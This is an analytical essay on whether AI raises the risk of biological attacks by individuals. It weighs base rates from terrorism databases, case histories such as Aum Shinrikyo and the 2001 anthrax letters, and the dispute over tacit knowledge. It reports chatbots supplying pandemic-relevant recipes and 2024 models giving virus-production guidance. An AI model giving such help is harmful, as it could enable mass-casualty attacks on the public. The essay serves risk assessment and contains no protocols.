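# Do AI bioweapon risks materialise? Base rates for the misuse of dangerous technologies by individuals

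## The argument from attacks that have not happened

A biological attack is the deliberate release of a disease-causing organism or a biological toxin to harm people, animals or crops. During the twentieth century, several states built biological weapons in large, secret programmes. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, governments and researchers have worried that artificial intelligence could let a single person build similar weapons. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, carried a sealed container of test tubes into a briefing next to the White House. According to Hersman and Nelson (2026) in *TIME*, the tubes held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if someone assembled them properly, and Casagrande had got the recipe from a chatbot.

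Nobody is known to have followed such a recipe to the end. Some biologists, defence analysts and AI researchers infer that the danger was overstated, and their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. The tools of biology have been spreading to individuals for decades.
2. No one has documented an outbreak that began with a release from a home laboratory.
3. The public has had capable chatbots since late 2022.
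4. No one has publicly documented casualties from an AI-assisted biological attack.
5. Therefore the threat that AI adds is small.

The four premises are broadly true, though each needs qualifying. The tools have spread unevenly. According to BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics*, reading DNA in 2025 cost a millionth of what it did in 2003, while the cost of writing it has fallen only about twentyfold since 2005. Audrey Kurth Cronin, in Combating Terrorism Center's *Biology's Tectonic Shifts and Novel Risks*, prefers the word "diffusion" to "proliferation" because the older word suggests known weapons passing between a few secret facilities. Neighbor (2016) was already reporting warnings about the trend a decade ago in *Accessible Synthetic Biology Raises New Concerns for DIY Biological Warfare*, and sceptics can fairly say that the attacks they warned of have not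 happened since.

The premise excludes the 2001 anthrax attacks only because it specifies a "home laboratory". That year someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher at a government laboratory, and that he acted alone, as Peter Bergen recounts in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal.

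People who count biological incidents also sometimes mix three kinds of event. In a deliberate attack, somebody uses a real agent to cause harm. In an accidental release, a pathogen escapes from people who meant to contain it. The Hoover Institution, in a discussion of laboratory accidents, cites the case of Janet Parker, a medical photographer who was the last person to die of smallpox. She died in 1978, after the virus escaped from a laboratory in the building where she worked. In a hoax, somebody posts a harmless powder or falsely claims to have released something, causing alarm and expense but no infections. The premise about home laboratories covers both attacks and accidents, but the premise about AI covers only attacks.

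Press coverage from the autumn of 2026 describes people asking AI models for help, but no casualties from an AI-assisted attack. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina summarised five cases in which users sought help from Anthropic's Claude models with work on pathogens or toxins; the company detected the activity and banned the accounts. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, urged governments to build defences before AI-enabled bioweapons become "demonstrably effective", which implies that they are not yet. However, the public record is incomplete because key evidence about malicious actors and the technical obstacles they face remains confidential, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The premise can therefore be only that no one has publicly documented an AI-assisted attack.

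### Base rates, uplift and expected harm

The step from the premises to the conclusion depends on base rates and reference classes. A base rate is how often a kind of event happens in a given population and period, before accounting for anything special about the case at hand. Suppose a town has 1,000 homes and burglars break into five of them in a typical year. The base rate of burglary is then 1 in 200 per home per year. A tenant on the ground floor may object that the whole town is the wrong comparison and count only the town's 200 ground-floor flats, where burglars broke into four, or 1 in 50. The set of past cases chosen as similar enough to supply a base rate is called the reference class, and changing it here quadruples the estimated risk.

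An AI system's uplift is how much more a person can do with it than with the other tools they have, such as a search engine. Similarly, the uplift from online lock-picking videos is whatever they enable a would-be burglar to do beyond what a locksmith's manual in the public library already allowed. A lone actor is one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or organisation, like a burglar who works for himself rather than for a gang.

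Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. If a burglary costs $4,000, a 1-in-200 annual chance of one has an expected cost of $20 a year. A gas explosion that destroys a $1 million house has the same expected cost at annual odds of 1 in 50,000, although few people will ever see one. An epidemic attack, meaning the deliberate release of a transmissible pathogen that kills more than 10,000 people, is comparable to the gas explosion. A long period without such an attack is some evidence of how often they happen, but not of how much damage one would do.

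### Three different conclusions

"The threat from AI is small" can mean that a biological attack is improbable in any given year, that AI has not so far made an attack more probable, or that AI will not do so in future. Writers switch between these meanings, though a person can consistently accept one and reject the others. Suppose, for illustration, that AI chatbots raised the yearly chance of an epidemic attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. An attack would still be improbable in any given year, despite the tenfold increase in risk. The chance of four years without an attack would be 99.96% at the lower rate and 99.6% at the higher one, so four such years would provide almost no evidence about whether AI had raised the risk.

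The claim that attacks are rare depends on a good historical count and a defensible reference class. Justin Leopold-Cohen, a homeland security analyst, makes the plainest version of this claim in the Global Security Review article *Is Bioterrorism Really on the Horizon?* The article cites START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, which recorded 366 incidents of domestic terrorism in the United States between January 2023 and September 2024. More than 90% involved firearms, incendiary devices or explosives, and ten involved chemicals. Leopold-Cohen concludes that fears of scientifically advanced attacks are "closer to fear mongering than reality".

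The tally is sound evidence about what terrorists usually do, but weaker evidence about biological weapons, because the dataset has no biological category. Leopold-Cohen uses the ten chemical incidents as a stand-in, and these include a pepper spray, a novelty stink spray and an attempted poisoning with a plant toxin. The tally also gives every incident equal weight, which is appropriate for estimating frequency but not expected harm.

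Showing that AI has made no difference so far requires a comparison of similar people attempting similar work with and without AI, and an explanation of how success at that work bears on a real attack. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) looked for such evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. Their review, by thirteen researchers at universities, research institutes and the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, is the main sceptical document from the first two years of the chatbot era. They examined two ways in which AI might help an attacker. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, might supply information and plans. Specialised biological tools, which predict or design proteins and genetic sequences, might help an attacker make something new.

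Peppin and colleagues found four published studies on language models. One had no comparison group limited to the internet. Two, with 45 and 100 participants, found no statistically significant advantage for people with a model. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without enough detail to judge the statistics. Peppin and colleagues found no known case of real-world harm from biological tools, and they stressed that the tools make errors, good data are scarce and making any physical product would still require laboratory skill. They also pointed out that getting information is an early step between a malicious intention and a release, and that no study had measured how help at that stage changes the odds of a release.

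Without that link, nobody had demonstrated the danger or ruled it out. A trial with 45 participants can easily miss a modest effect. Peppin and colleagues judged biological harm from AI to be "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", and they called outright dismissal irresponsible. They declined to forecast that AI will not matter, so people who cite the review as proof of this are misreading it.

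It also reflects when it was written. Where the researchers in those studies named the models, they were of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation. In spring 2025 the non-profit SecureBio introduced a test of virology troubleshooting on which OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* That December, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. High test scores don't show that attacks will follow, and a later trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit in laboratory work from mid-2025 models. But the scores change the meaning of the premise about chatbots, because the public has had models with this kind of skill for less than half of the four years it has had chatbots.

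Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, reaches a similar conclusion about the present for a different reason. Drawing on interviews with laboratory practitioners, Olvera grants that AI makes parts of the work easier, but argues that it also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so a person choosing among weapons still has no reason to pick the biological one. This is a good argument about someone who wants to do damage and does not care how, but it is weaker for someone set on using disease, and it would fail if AI reduced the difficulty of biological weapons faster than that of the alternatives. Olvera allows for something like this, naming robotics and automated laboratories among the developments that could shift the balance.

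The forecast that AI will not raise the risk requires the most support. There must be a reason to think that better AI cannot lower the remaining obstacles, or that safeguards (the measures companies take to refuse, detect or block dangerous use) will hold as models improve. Belshaw, in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, reproduces parts of an essay that gives such a reason, by Claus Wilke, a biologist who has designed viruses computationally. Wilke argues that deadlier viruses tend to spread less easily, and that no AI can overcome this trade-off by reasoning alone, without long and expensive experiments that nobody has done. He accepts that an AI-designed agent might one day kill hundreds or a couple of thousand people, but does not expect one that kills millions for at least a few decades.

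Wilke's argument is about newly designed viruses and leaves open whether AI could help someone obtain or produce an existing pathogen. Wilke also thinks COVID-19 was close to the worst that a virus can do, which is not very comforting, since it killed many millions. Given the recent pace of progress, "a few decades" is also a long time to promise. Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, reports in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) that about one in a thousand computer-designed binding proteins worked in 2022, compared with half in 2025. He therefore expects the team and budget needed for virus engineering to keep shrinking, but he agrees with the sceptics that present tools cannot invent a virus from nothing and that people using them still need physical supplies.

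### From probability to priorities

Much of the sceptical writing of 2026 is about what governments should focus on. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026), two specialists in American policy on unconventional weapons, complain that hypothetical AI-enabled attacks dominate the headlines while China rethinks biological warfare and Russia uses a chemical agent in Ukraine. They concede that the concerns about AI "may be valid", but object to letting a scenario draw attention away from existing threats before anyone has produced a proper threat assessment. They want policy to rest on data from real incidents, and add that the US government stopped funding one of the main databases of such incidents in 2024.

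Demanding real incidents as evidence works well where incidents are frequent and each does limited damage. It works badly for an epidemic attack, because the policy exists to prevent the incident that would provide the evidence. History does support Arnold and Mauroni, though. After September 2001, American officials' fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped take the country to war in Iraq. Bergen's survey shows that the terrorist groups of the following two decades, some of them rich and well staffed, managed only crude chemical devices. Yet Bergen expects AI and synthetic biology to break this pattern, and quotes Thomas Schelling's warning against confusing "the unfamiliar with the improbable". One of Bergen's reasons is weak, namely that the alarm is more credible because it comes from the heads of AI companies rather than from politicians. Those executives have products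 to sell, and Jetelina wonders how much of the talk is hype ahead of a stock market listing.

In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni narrows the question to whether an angry, untrained loner with a high-school education could really turn a chatbot's answers into a working weapon without having an accident or telling anyone. Mauroni also asks why such a person would not simply buy a rifle, and how much the government should spend on so remote a risk when a natural pandemic is far more likely. The last question is about expected harm, so answering it requires an estimate of the damage as well as the odds. Hersman and Nelson, who take AI risk seriously, share part of this complaint. They think AI companies concentrate too much on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and too little on states, organised groups and chemical weapons.

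### The case that the barriers are falling

Brent, McKelvey and Matheny (2024) take the opposite view in *The New Bioweapons*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay by a biologist and two members of the RAND Corporation, one of them its president. They compare COVID-19 to the tests in which companies hire experts to break into their computer systems and expose weak points, and they argue that human society failed. By the end of 2022 the virus had infected three out of four Americans. The death toll stayed relatively modest mainly because the virus was only modestly lethal, not because anyone had brought it under control. Sixty years of research have taught scientists how to make viruses deadlier, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. They believe that biological technology, "now boosted by artificial intelligence", has made diseases easier to produce than ever before. They acknowledge that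 some people still cannot get into the right laboratories, but maintain that "those barriers are falling apart", a passage Hiebert quotes in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*

The comparison with COVID-19 is about how bad an attack could be and is no evidence that anyone will attempt one. The claim about barriers does bear on probability, but it relies on a fact that sceptics also start from, which is that access has spread. Brent and colleagues conclude that the danger is rising as a result, while sceptics point out that access has been spreading for decades with no such attack and conclude that lack of access was never the main obstacle. The United States produces nearly 10,000 new PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, according to Transformer's article, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare, which supports the sceptics. Steph Batalis, a Georgetown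 University researcher quoted in the article, says that having the skill does not necessarily mean wanting to use a biological weapon.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replies in effect that biologists are the wrong reference class. In his view, the people to worry about are those who already want to kill but lack the ability, which AI would give them. If lack of skill has stopped such people, the scarcity of past attacks is a poor guide to a world in which they have expert help. If hardly anyone wants to use disease as a weapon, that help changes little. Batalis doubts that anyone can yet tell which explanation is right, because there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks to learn from.

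## The record of biological attacks by individuals and small groups

Batalis's figure of fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks is one of several defensible counts. Published totals range from 21 to 180, partly because they cover different periods but mostly because they count different things. Some include hoaxes. Some include plans that never led to an attack, while others count only attacks that took place, and several leave out anyone who had no political or religious cause.

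### What the datasets count

The Global Terrorism Database is START's list of more than 200,000 terrorist events worldwide since 1970. Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022), in *Bioterrorism*, searched it for biological weapons and found 33 attacks between 1970 and 2019, about 0.02% of all terrorist attacks. The attacks killed nine people and injured 806. Twenty-one took place in the United States, and no other country had more than three. *Going Viral: Implications of COVID-19 for Bioterrorism*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center, gives a count of 38 attacks from the same database for the same years.

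Both totals count events, and one attacker can produce many events. According to Tin and colleagues, anthrax was the most common agent, and a single suspect in the United States was responsible for the vast majority of the attacks. A single event also accounts for most of the injuries: a mass poisoning in Oregon in 1984 made an estimated 751 people ill, which would be more than nine-tenths of all the injuries in fifty years.

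*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998) covers a much wider range of cases. Seth Carus, a researcher at the US National Defense University, searched public sources for every twentieth-century case in which someone used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent, whatever the motive. The 2001 revision lists 269 allegations, 20 of them about covert action by states. Carus could confirm 180 of the rest. In 137 of these, someone made a threat or staged a hoax. In ten, someone showed interest but never acquired an agent, and in twelve, someone acquired one but did not use it. The other 21 were cases of use or attempted use, 16 by criminals and five by terrorist groups. Only one of the five groups is known to have harmed anyone, although a Polish official claimed that resistance fighters had killed 200 Germans with biological agents during the Second World War.

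Carus saw an "explosion of interest" in the 1990s, when 153 of the 180 confirmed cases occurred. But in 94 of those 153, the perpetrator could not be classified as a terrorist or a criminal, and almost all such unclassified cases were anthrax hoaxes. The 1990s share of terrorist cases also rose as the research continued, from three of 12 in an early version of the study to 19 of 27 by 2001. Some of the 1990s increase in cases may be real, but recent cases are also easier to find.

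START also maintains specialised databases of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) incidents, the first of which was Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN). War on the Rocks described an early version as covering only ideologically motivated incidents since 1990, but including everything from plots to actual use. According to *Going Viral*, POICN held 107 biological incidents by its 2017 update. It covers a much shorter period than the Global Terrorism Database but has nearly three times as many biological incidents, largely because it includes plots.

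START later built the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database on top of POICN, according to its announcement of the CBRN Data Suite and Portal. The two databases therefore share most of their cases, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023) analysed the newer database for 1990 to 2020 in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*. They found 565 events. The 123 that involved biological agents caused 19 deaths and 59 injuries.

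The newer figures include twice as many deaths as the 2022 study but only a small fraction of the injuries. The injury count is lower because the newer database begins six years after the Oregon poisoning. The higher death count is harder to explain. *Foundational Datasets* (2025), a report on the same database by the START researcher Markus Binder, counts 546 people killed by CBRN agents of all kinds between 1990 and mid-2024. Tin and colleagues counted 980 deaths in fewer years and fewer events. They probably included everyone who died in an attack, even those killed by a bomb or bullet. If so, the 19 biological deaths may also be too high.

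Of the 593 events in Binder's version, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and 28 of those used a biological agent. About half of all biological events, including plots, involved toxins, which are poisons that living things produce and cannot spread from person to person. Since 2011, every biological attack in the database has used a toxin.

### One in five

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, used the START database to estimate how often people who want an unconventional weapon manage to get one. Righetti counted 581 attempts to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, of which 263 (45%) succeeded. For biological agents, 26 of 130 attempts (20%) succeeded. Individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in 10 of 48 attempts (21%).

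These numbers are very close to Binder's, which were 284 attacks among 593 events, and 28 biological attacks among roughly 132 biological events. So Righetti's "successes" are probably attacks and attempted attacks, not acquisitions of weapons. A plot can involve one without the other. Police may arrest someone who has a finished toxin but has not used it, or a group may spray a harmless liquid that it believes is deadly. The safer reading is that about one in five known biological plots by individuals got as far as an attempted attack. Some of those ten attempts may have hurt nobody.

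Righetti also notes that such databases record successes more readily than failures, so the true share is probably lower. The share is higher in Carus's cases, where eight of the 14 terrorist groups with a confirmed interest in biological agents, excluding those that only made threats, acquired one. But 14 is a very small sample, and some of the eight were large organisations.

A bigger problem for studying lone actors is that START's ideological event database leaves out purely criminal cases. Criminals were responsible for 16 of the 21 uses that Carus confirmed. Binder describes a separate START database of 541 individual perpetrators. Of the 184 who acted alone, 136 had criminal motives. Individuals account for 14% of the events in the ideological database, but 87% of the 71 events in a trial database of criminal cases that START has begun to compile. Four of the five toxin attacks on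 the US president since 2012 are missing from the ideological database because the motive was plainly criminal.

*Going Viral* found personal grudges, delusions and similar motives in about 17% of POICN's biological incidents, so the database does not apply its ideological filter consistently. An analyst who uses it to count lone actors leaves out most of them. This omission is hard to justify when estimating what individuals can do, because poisoners face the same practical difficulties whatever their motive. It makes more sense when estimating who might want an epidemic, since someone who wants to kill a relative or a business rival has no use for one.

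Binder identified 12 individuals who each killed at least five people with CBRN agents, causing 203 deaths in total. All 12 had a criminal motive, and only one was known to have an advanced education. These figures cover all kinds of CBRN agent, and chemicals dominate START's data, so they are better evidence about poisoners in general than about people who use pathogens.

### Four cases

In September 1984, members of the Rajneeshees, a religious movement with a large commune in rural Oregon, deliberately infected local people with *Salmonella*, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. They wanted to keep residents from voting in a local election. An estimated 751 people fell ill and about 45 of them went to hospital, but nobody died. The attack was technically crude and had a large organisation behind it, but Carus found no other terrorist attack in the twentieth century in which a biological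 agent verifiably made people ill.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had much more money and much larger ambitions. Righetti puts its spending on weapons of mass destruction at about $60 million, adjusted for inflation. Its members included skilled scientists, some trained in microbiology. The cult repeatedly tried to release biological agents in the early 1990s, but Carus found no evidence that it had produced any, and none of the attempts is known to have harmed anyone. Carus's table of confirmed uses still includes the cult because of these attempts. It eventually killed people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical nerve agent.

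The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who died before he could stand trial, sent the anthrax letters of 2001. He had long experience with anthrax and the use of a government laboratory, both of which Aum's scientists lacked. If the FBI was right, his case fits Binder's conclusion that sophisticated biological work by non-state actors is extremely uncommon and limited to criminal activity involving insiders. The effect of the letters went beyond the five deaths. Thirteen years later, the federal budget for biodefence was nearly 11 times what it had been at the time of the attacks, according to Tin and colleagues.

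In June 2018, German police arrested a jihadist in Cologne who had produced ricin, a plant toxin. Unlike Aum, he succeeded in making the agent he set out to make, but he never used it and nobody was hurt. His case therefore belongs in a count of weapons obtained but not in a count of attacks.

The Rajneeshees and Aum were organisations with many members, so Ivins and the Cologne plotter are better guides to what a person can do alone. Ivins had years of professional experience, and the Cologne plotter made a toxin, which cannot spread from person to person. Neither case shows an amateur producing a transmissible pathogen, but both are evidence against the claim that individuals can't make biological weapons at all.

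### Home and unlicensed laboratories

START's databases are of little help in checking the claim that no outbreak has begun in a home laboratory. The event database includes only intentional incidents that involve actual, planned or threatened violence by someone independent of a state. It would therefore exclude an accidental release from a garage. It would also exclude an unlicensed laboratory full of pathogens, unless investigators could show that the owner meant to hurt people. Such laboratories are discovered in other ways, often by luck.

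The best-known example is the illegal laboratory in Reedley, California. Officials found it because the building broke local regulations. Righetti, discussing how little oversight there is, stresses that they did not know it was a biological laboratory. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed were reassured that the authorities have found and closed illegal laboratories. But detection seems sporadic to Righetti, who thinks a lone actor's smaller operation might be even harder to notice. Reedley supports this view, because a tidier laboratory in a compliant building could have gone on operating.

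Finding a laboratory or a dangerous sample also doesn't show what the owner meant to do with it. Carus describes Larry Wayne Harris, an American with links to white supremacist groups who acquired plague bacteria in the 1990s. Harris claimed to be researching treatments for the disease, and investigators found no evidence of a worse purpose. Thomas Lavy, a survivalist living in Arkansas, killed himself after his arrest in 1995 for possessing ricin, and nobody established why he had it. Carus could not confidently label either man a terrorist or a criminal. Such cases make foiled attacks hard to count, because including every dangerous find would overestimate the threat, while including only proven plots would miss people who would have gone on to attack.

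Most people who take up amateur biology have no wish to hurt anyone. Righetti cites reports of working garage laboratories from as early as 2010, and organisations that teach laboratory skills to hobbyists. The lack of any documented outbreak since then is some evidence that hobbyists are careful, or that the organisms they work with are mostly harmless. It is much weaker evidence about deliberate attacks, for which the relevant group is people who try to grow dangerous pathogens outside licensed laboratories. The Reedley case suggests that the authorities don't know how many of them there are.

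The same gap affects estimates of accidents. If 10,000 hobbyists work only with harmless organisms and ten people secretly keep dangerous ones, the lack of recorded accidents among the 10,000 is almost no evidence about the ten. Investigators also might not trace a small release back to a garage, because a few cases of an ordinary infection would look the same as cases from any other source.

### From attempts to epidemics

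According to *Biological warfare and bioterrorism*, an online course on non-proliferation, few terrorists have contemplated using biological agents, fewer have made a serious effort to develop them, and fewer still have tried to use them. The table gives rough yearly averages for different ways of counting cases. Its rows overlap and cover different periods, so they cannot be added, and dividing one by another does not give a success rate.

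| What counts | Period | Number | Average per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological plots and attacks involving a biological agent | 1990–2020 | 123 | 4.0 | Tin and colleagues (2023) |
| Confirmed cases with any motive, including threats and hoaxes | 20th century | 180 | 1.8 | Carus |
| Ideological attacks and attempted attacks | 1990–mid-2024 | 28 | 0.8 | Binder |
| Terrorist attacks | 1970–2019 | 33 | 0.7 | Tin and colleagues (2022) |
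| Confirmed uses by terrorists or criminals | 20th century | 21 | 0.2 | Carus |
| Deaths in terrorist attacks | 1970–2019 | 9 | 0.2 | Tin and colleagues (2022) |
| Epidemic attacks | 1970–2019 | 0 | 0 | Tin and colleagues (2022) |

The record averages four biological incidents a year and one death every five or six years, so a writer can alarm or reassure readers by choosing which figure to report. Neither figure is the base rate of epidemic attacks, of which the record contains none. *Going Viral* likewise found no evidence of a successful mass-casualty attack with any contagious agent.

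The higher rows are evidence about epidemics only to the extent that the people in them might have wanted to cause one, and most of them probably did not. The Rajneeshees wanted to lower voter turnout. Dark Harvest, another of Carus's five terrorist groups, dumped contaminated soil outside a British defence laboratory to protest about an island that the military had polluted with anthrax during the Second World War. The group apparently had no interest in hurting anyone.

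Carus identified at least two exceptions, Aum and R.I.S.E., which clearly wanted to kill on a huge scale. Steven Pera and Allan Schwander founded R.I.S.E. in Chicago in the 1970s to kill most of humanity so that the species could start again. Righetti drew on a review of past cases that found about two people with a science degree who might plausibly have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could have. Righetti used a rate of two per 30 years, assuming that undocumented cases roughly offset the chance that these people would not really have chosen a virus. That rate depends on a judgement about the intentions of a few people, and another reader of the same files could easily count none or five.

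Binder's data also show that ideological CBRN events of all kinds have generally become less frequent since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. This decline is not evidence about AI, because the data end in June 2024, about a year and a half after the release of ChatGPT, and details of recent plots often become public years later.

### What the record leaves out

Binder's team used only public sources, without restricted government documents or interviews with investigators. More than half of the events in the database are plots that never became attacks, but it includes only plots that were discovered and made public. Someone who works on a weapon for a few weekends, fails and throws everything away leaves nothing for a researcher to find. Binder knows of 32 CBRN plots that the plotters abandoned, 12 of which led to a conventional plot instead, and suggests that many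 people who carried out conventional attacks may first have considered an unconventional one.

Police forces don't always publicise the plots they stop. In the United States, state and local agencies have no duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they handle themselves, according to a 2022 federal assessment that Righetti quotes. Even so, the United States is probably better documented than most countries. It accounts for 21% of the events in Binder's database and 35% of the known perpetrators, which Binder attributes mainly to its relatively open courts. Of China's 24 events in 35 years, 22 come from 1998, when the government reported a series of attacks by a single group. That spike probably owes more to the government's decision to publish than to a sudden change in the danger.

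Successful attacks can escape notice too. Carus observes that nearly all bioterrorists try to keep their use of an agent secret, often because the plan depends on people mistaking the outbreak for a natural one. The first official account of the Oregon poisonings, which made 751 people ill, appeared in 1997, 13 years later. A smaller attack could have stayed out of the official record altogether. An epidemic that killed more than 10,000 people would be impossible to overlook, but it might be difficult to prove that someone had started it deliberately.

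Ricin gives the clearest idea of how many cases the public record might miss. Righetti found about eight publicly known ricin incidents in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some of the experts Righetti consulted felt strongly that more than ten people a year actually set out to use it, over 30 times the public figure. This is only an impression from people who may have seen confidential cases, and Righetti's public figure comes from a Wikipedia list. But START's trial database of criminal cases also points to an undercount. About 20 of its events involved ricin, most of them between 2014 and 2023. If the American share of these matches the 62% for the database as a whole, there were about 12 in the United States in roughly ten years, or more than one a year. That is about four times the rate from the public list, and it still leaves out cases that never reached a court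 or a newspaper.

The factor for ricin may not apply to viruses. Ricin attracts people who want to poison a particular victim, and far fewer people may secretly try to make something contagious. There may also be a few who are known only to intelligence agencies.

If many failed attempts go unrecorded, biological attacks are harder to carry out than the public record suggests, as sceptics argue, but a tool that made them easier could also lead to many more successful attacks. Suppose a country has one successful attack every ten years. If the public record shows three attempts in that time, the success rate appears to be one in three. If there were really 100 attempts, it is only one in 100. Now suppose a new tool raises the success rate to one in two. With three attempts a decade, the country would suffer one or two successful attacks. With 100, it would suffer 50. The number of successful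 attacks before the tool arrived is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell which outcome to expect.

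## Why such attacks have been rare

Attacks may have been rare mainly because few people had the skill to carry them out, or mainly because few wanted to. AI could make attacks much more common if the main limit has been skill, but would change little if it has been desire. The number of past attacks is not enough to show which explanation is right, so each needs separate evidence.

Several obstacles probably operate at once. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed said that no single technical step stops every attempt, and compared the obstacles to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, which together block most things even though each has holes. The chances of getting past each obstacle multiply, so if each of two obstacles stops nine people in ten, only one person in 100 gets past both. Removing one obstacle makes success ten times as likely, and removing both makes it 100 times as likely.

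### Skill that instructions do not convey

The usual explanation is that such attacks are technically difficult, especially because they require tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to pass on in writing. A baker who can feel that a dough needs more water has tacit knowledge that the recipe leaves out. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 about knowledge that buyers and sellers cannot fully put into words, and to Michael Polanyi, who later made a similar argument about scientists.

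Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by working beside someone experienced. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to move a small amount of liquid correctly from one container to another. Someone working alone in a garage would often not know what had gone wrong, perhaps for weeks. On this view, a lack of instructions was never the obstacle, since scientists published most of them decades ago, and a chatbot that finds them faster helps only slightly.

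The best historical evidence comes from state programmes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how the designers of a Soviet anthrax weapon sent samples and extensive instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team of the designers came to work with them, and adapting the process to the new site took years of further testing. Even then, the product differed from the original. Something similar happened with a Soviet smallpox weapon.

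Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that no individual can have all the relevant tacit knowledge, because some of it is held by teams and organisations and tends to disappear when they break up. She also concludes that novices cannot tell good advice from bad, which matters because AI-generated instructions can contain critical errors that take some expertise to spot. She adds that people have predicted since the 1980s that each new technology would make expertise unnecessary, but the evidence from weapons programmes has not supported those predictions.

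The Soviet cases show that professionals with good instructions can fail for years. They are less informative about a lone actor, because the factories were meant to mass-produce weapons for a war. They are also old. Critics of the tacit-knowledge argument told Righetti that many of its examples date from the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory methods have since become simpler and training much easier to find. In *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, Revill and Jefferson (2014) partly accept this criticism. They think that neglecting tacit knowledge distorts perceptions of the threat, but also that information and communications technology had already partly eroded such knowledge when they wrote, eight years before ChatGPT.

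A more direct challenge comes from Brent and McKelvey (2025), who co-wrote *The New Bioweapons*. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues that AI companies' safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Its main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who bombed government offices in Oslo in 2011. He had no real scientific training, learned what he needed from the internet and solved unexpected problems. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses. They also asked three AI models from 2024 about producing a live virus, and judged the guidance accurate enough to help a motivated user.

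Breivik's case is good evidence that a determined loner can teach himself difficult technical work, but not of how often this happens, since Brent and McKelvey picked him because he succeeded. Bomb-makers also don't face the problem Olvera describes in biology, where a stray organism can multiply until it ruins an experiment. The conversations with AI models test only what a model can put into words, not whether a novice could act on it.

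Part of this dispute is about definitions. Brent and McKelvey break tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and ask which of them a model could explain. Ouagrham-Gormley objects that this works only for tips that one scientist could have told another, not for habits that scientists do not know they have or for what only a team knows. Both kinds of knowledge exist, and the disagreement is about how much of the necessary skill belongs to each. Righetti reports that OpenAI's o1 model did well on questions that virologists had written to be obscure to anyone outside their field or without hands-on experience. Some of what specialists regard as tacit is therefore either in print or can be worked out from published material.

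Experts still disagree widely about how much expertise it takes to make a pathogen. Some of those Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a PhD would struggle to reproduce a known pathogen outside their own speciality, while others thought that most novices could do it with online resources and courses. One anonymous reader of Olvera's article, who claims experience with DNA, said its account of tacit knowledge was slightly exaggerated and called Aum Shinrikyo a case of "freakish incompetence". Even the most sceptical specialists Olvera interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually make expertise easier to transfer. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center concludes that physical barriers, such as laboratories and trained staff, still matter but are weakening.

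### How many people could already do the work

If thousands of people already have the necessary skills and facilities, lack of ability cannot be the whole explanation. Olvera obtained two estimates of how many people in the United States have both. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, while Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute estimated 40 to 70. Each started with a large group of biologists and narrowed it by applying one requirement after another.

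| Step | Sharkey | Montague |
|---|---|---|
| Starting group | About 100,000 academics and doctoral students | 400,000–700,000 people, including industry PhDs and technicians |
| Basic laboratory skill | 75% | No separate cut |
| Suitable equipment | 20–30% | 10% |
| Specialised know-how | About a third | 10% |
| Long, unsupervised access to a laboratory | No cut | 1% |
| Result | 6,000–10,000 | 40–70 |

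Sharkey's percentages do not quite produce his totals. Taking 75% of 100,000 people and then 20–30% of those gives 15,000 to 22,500, but Olvera reports 20,000 to 30,000. Strict multiplication would have made the final range 5,000 to 7,500. This discrepancy is trivial compared with the gap between the two experts' estimates, which differ by more than a hundredfold.

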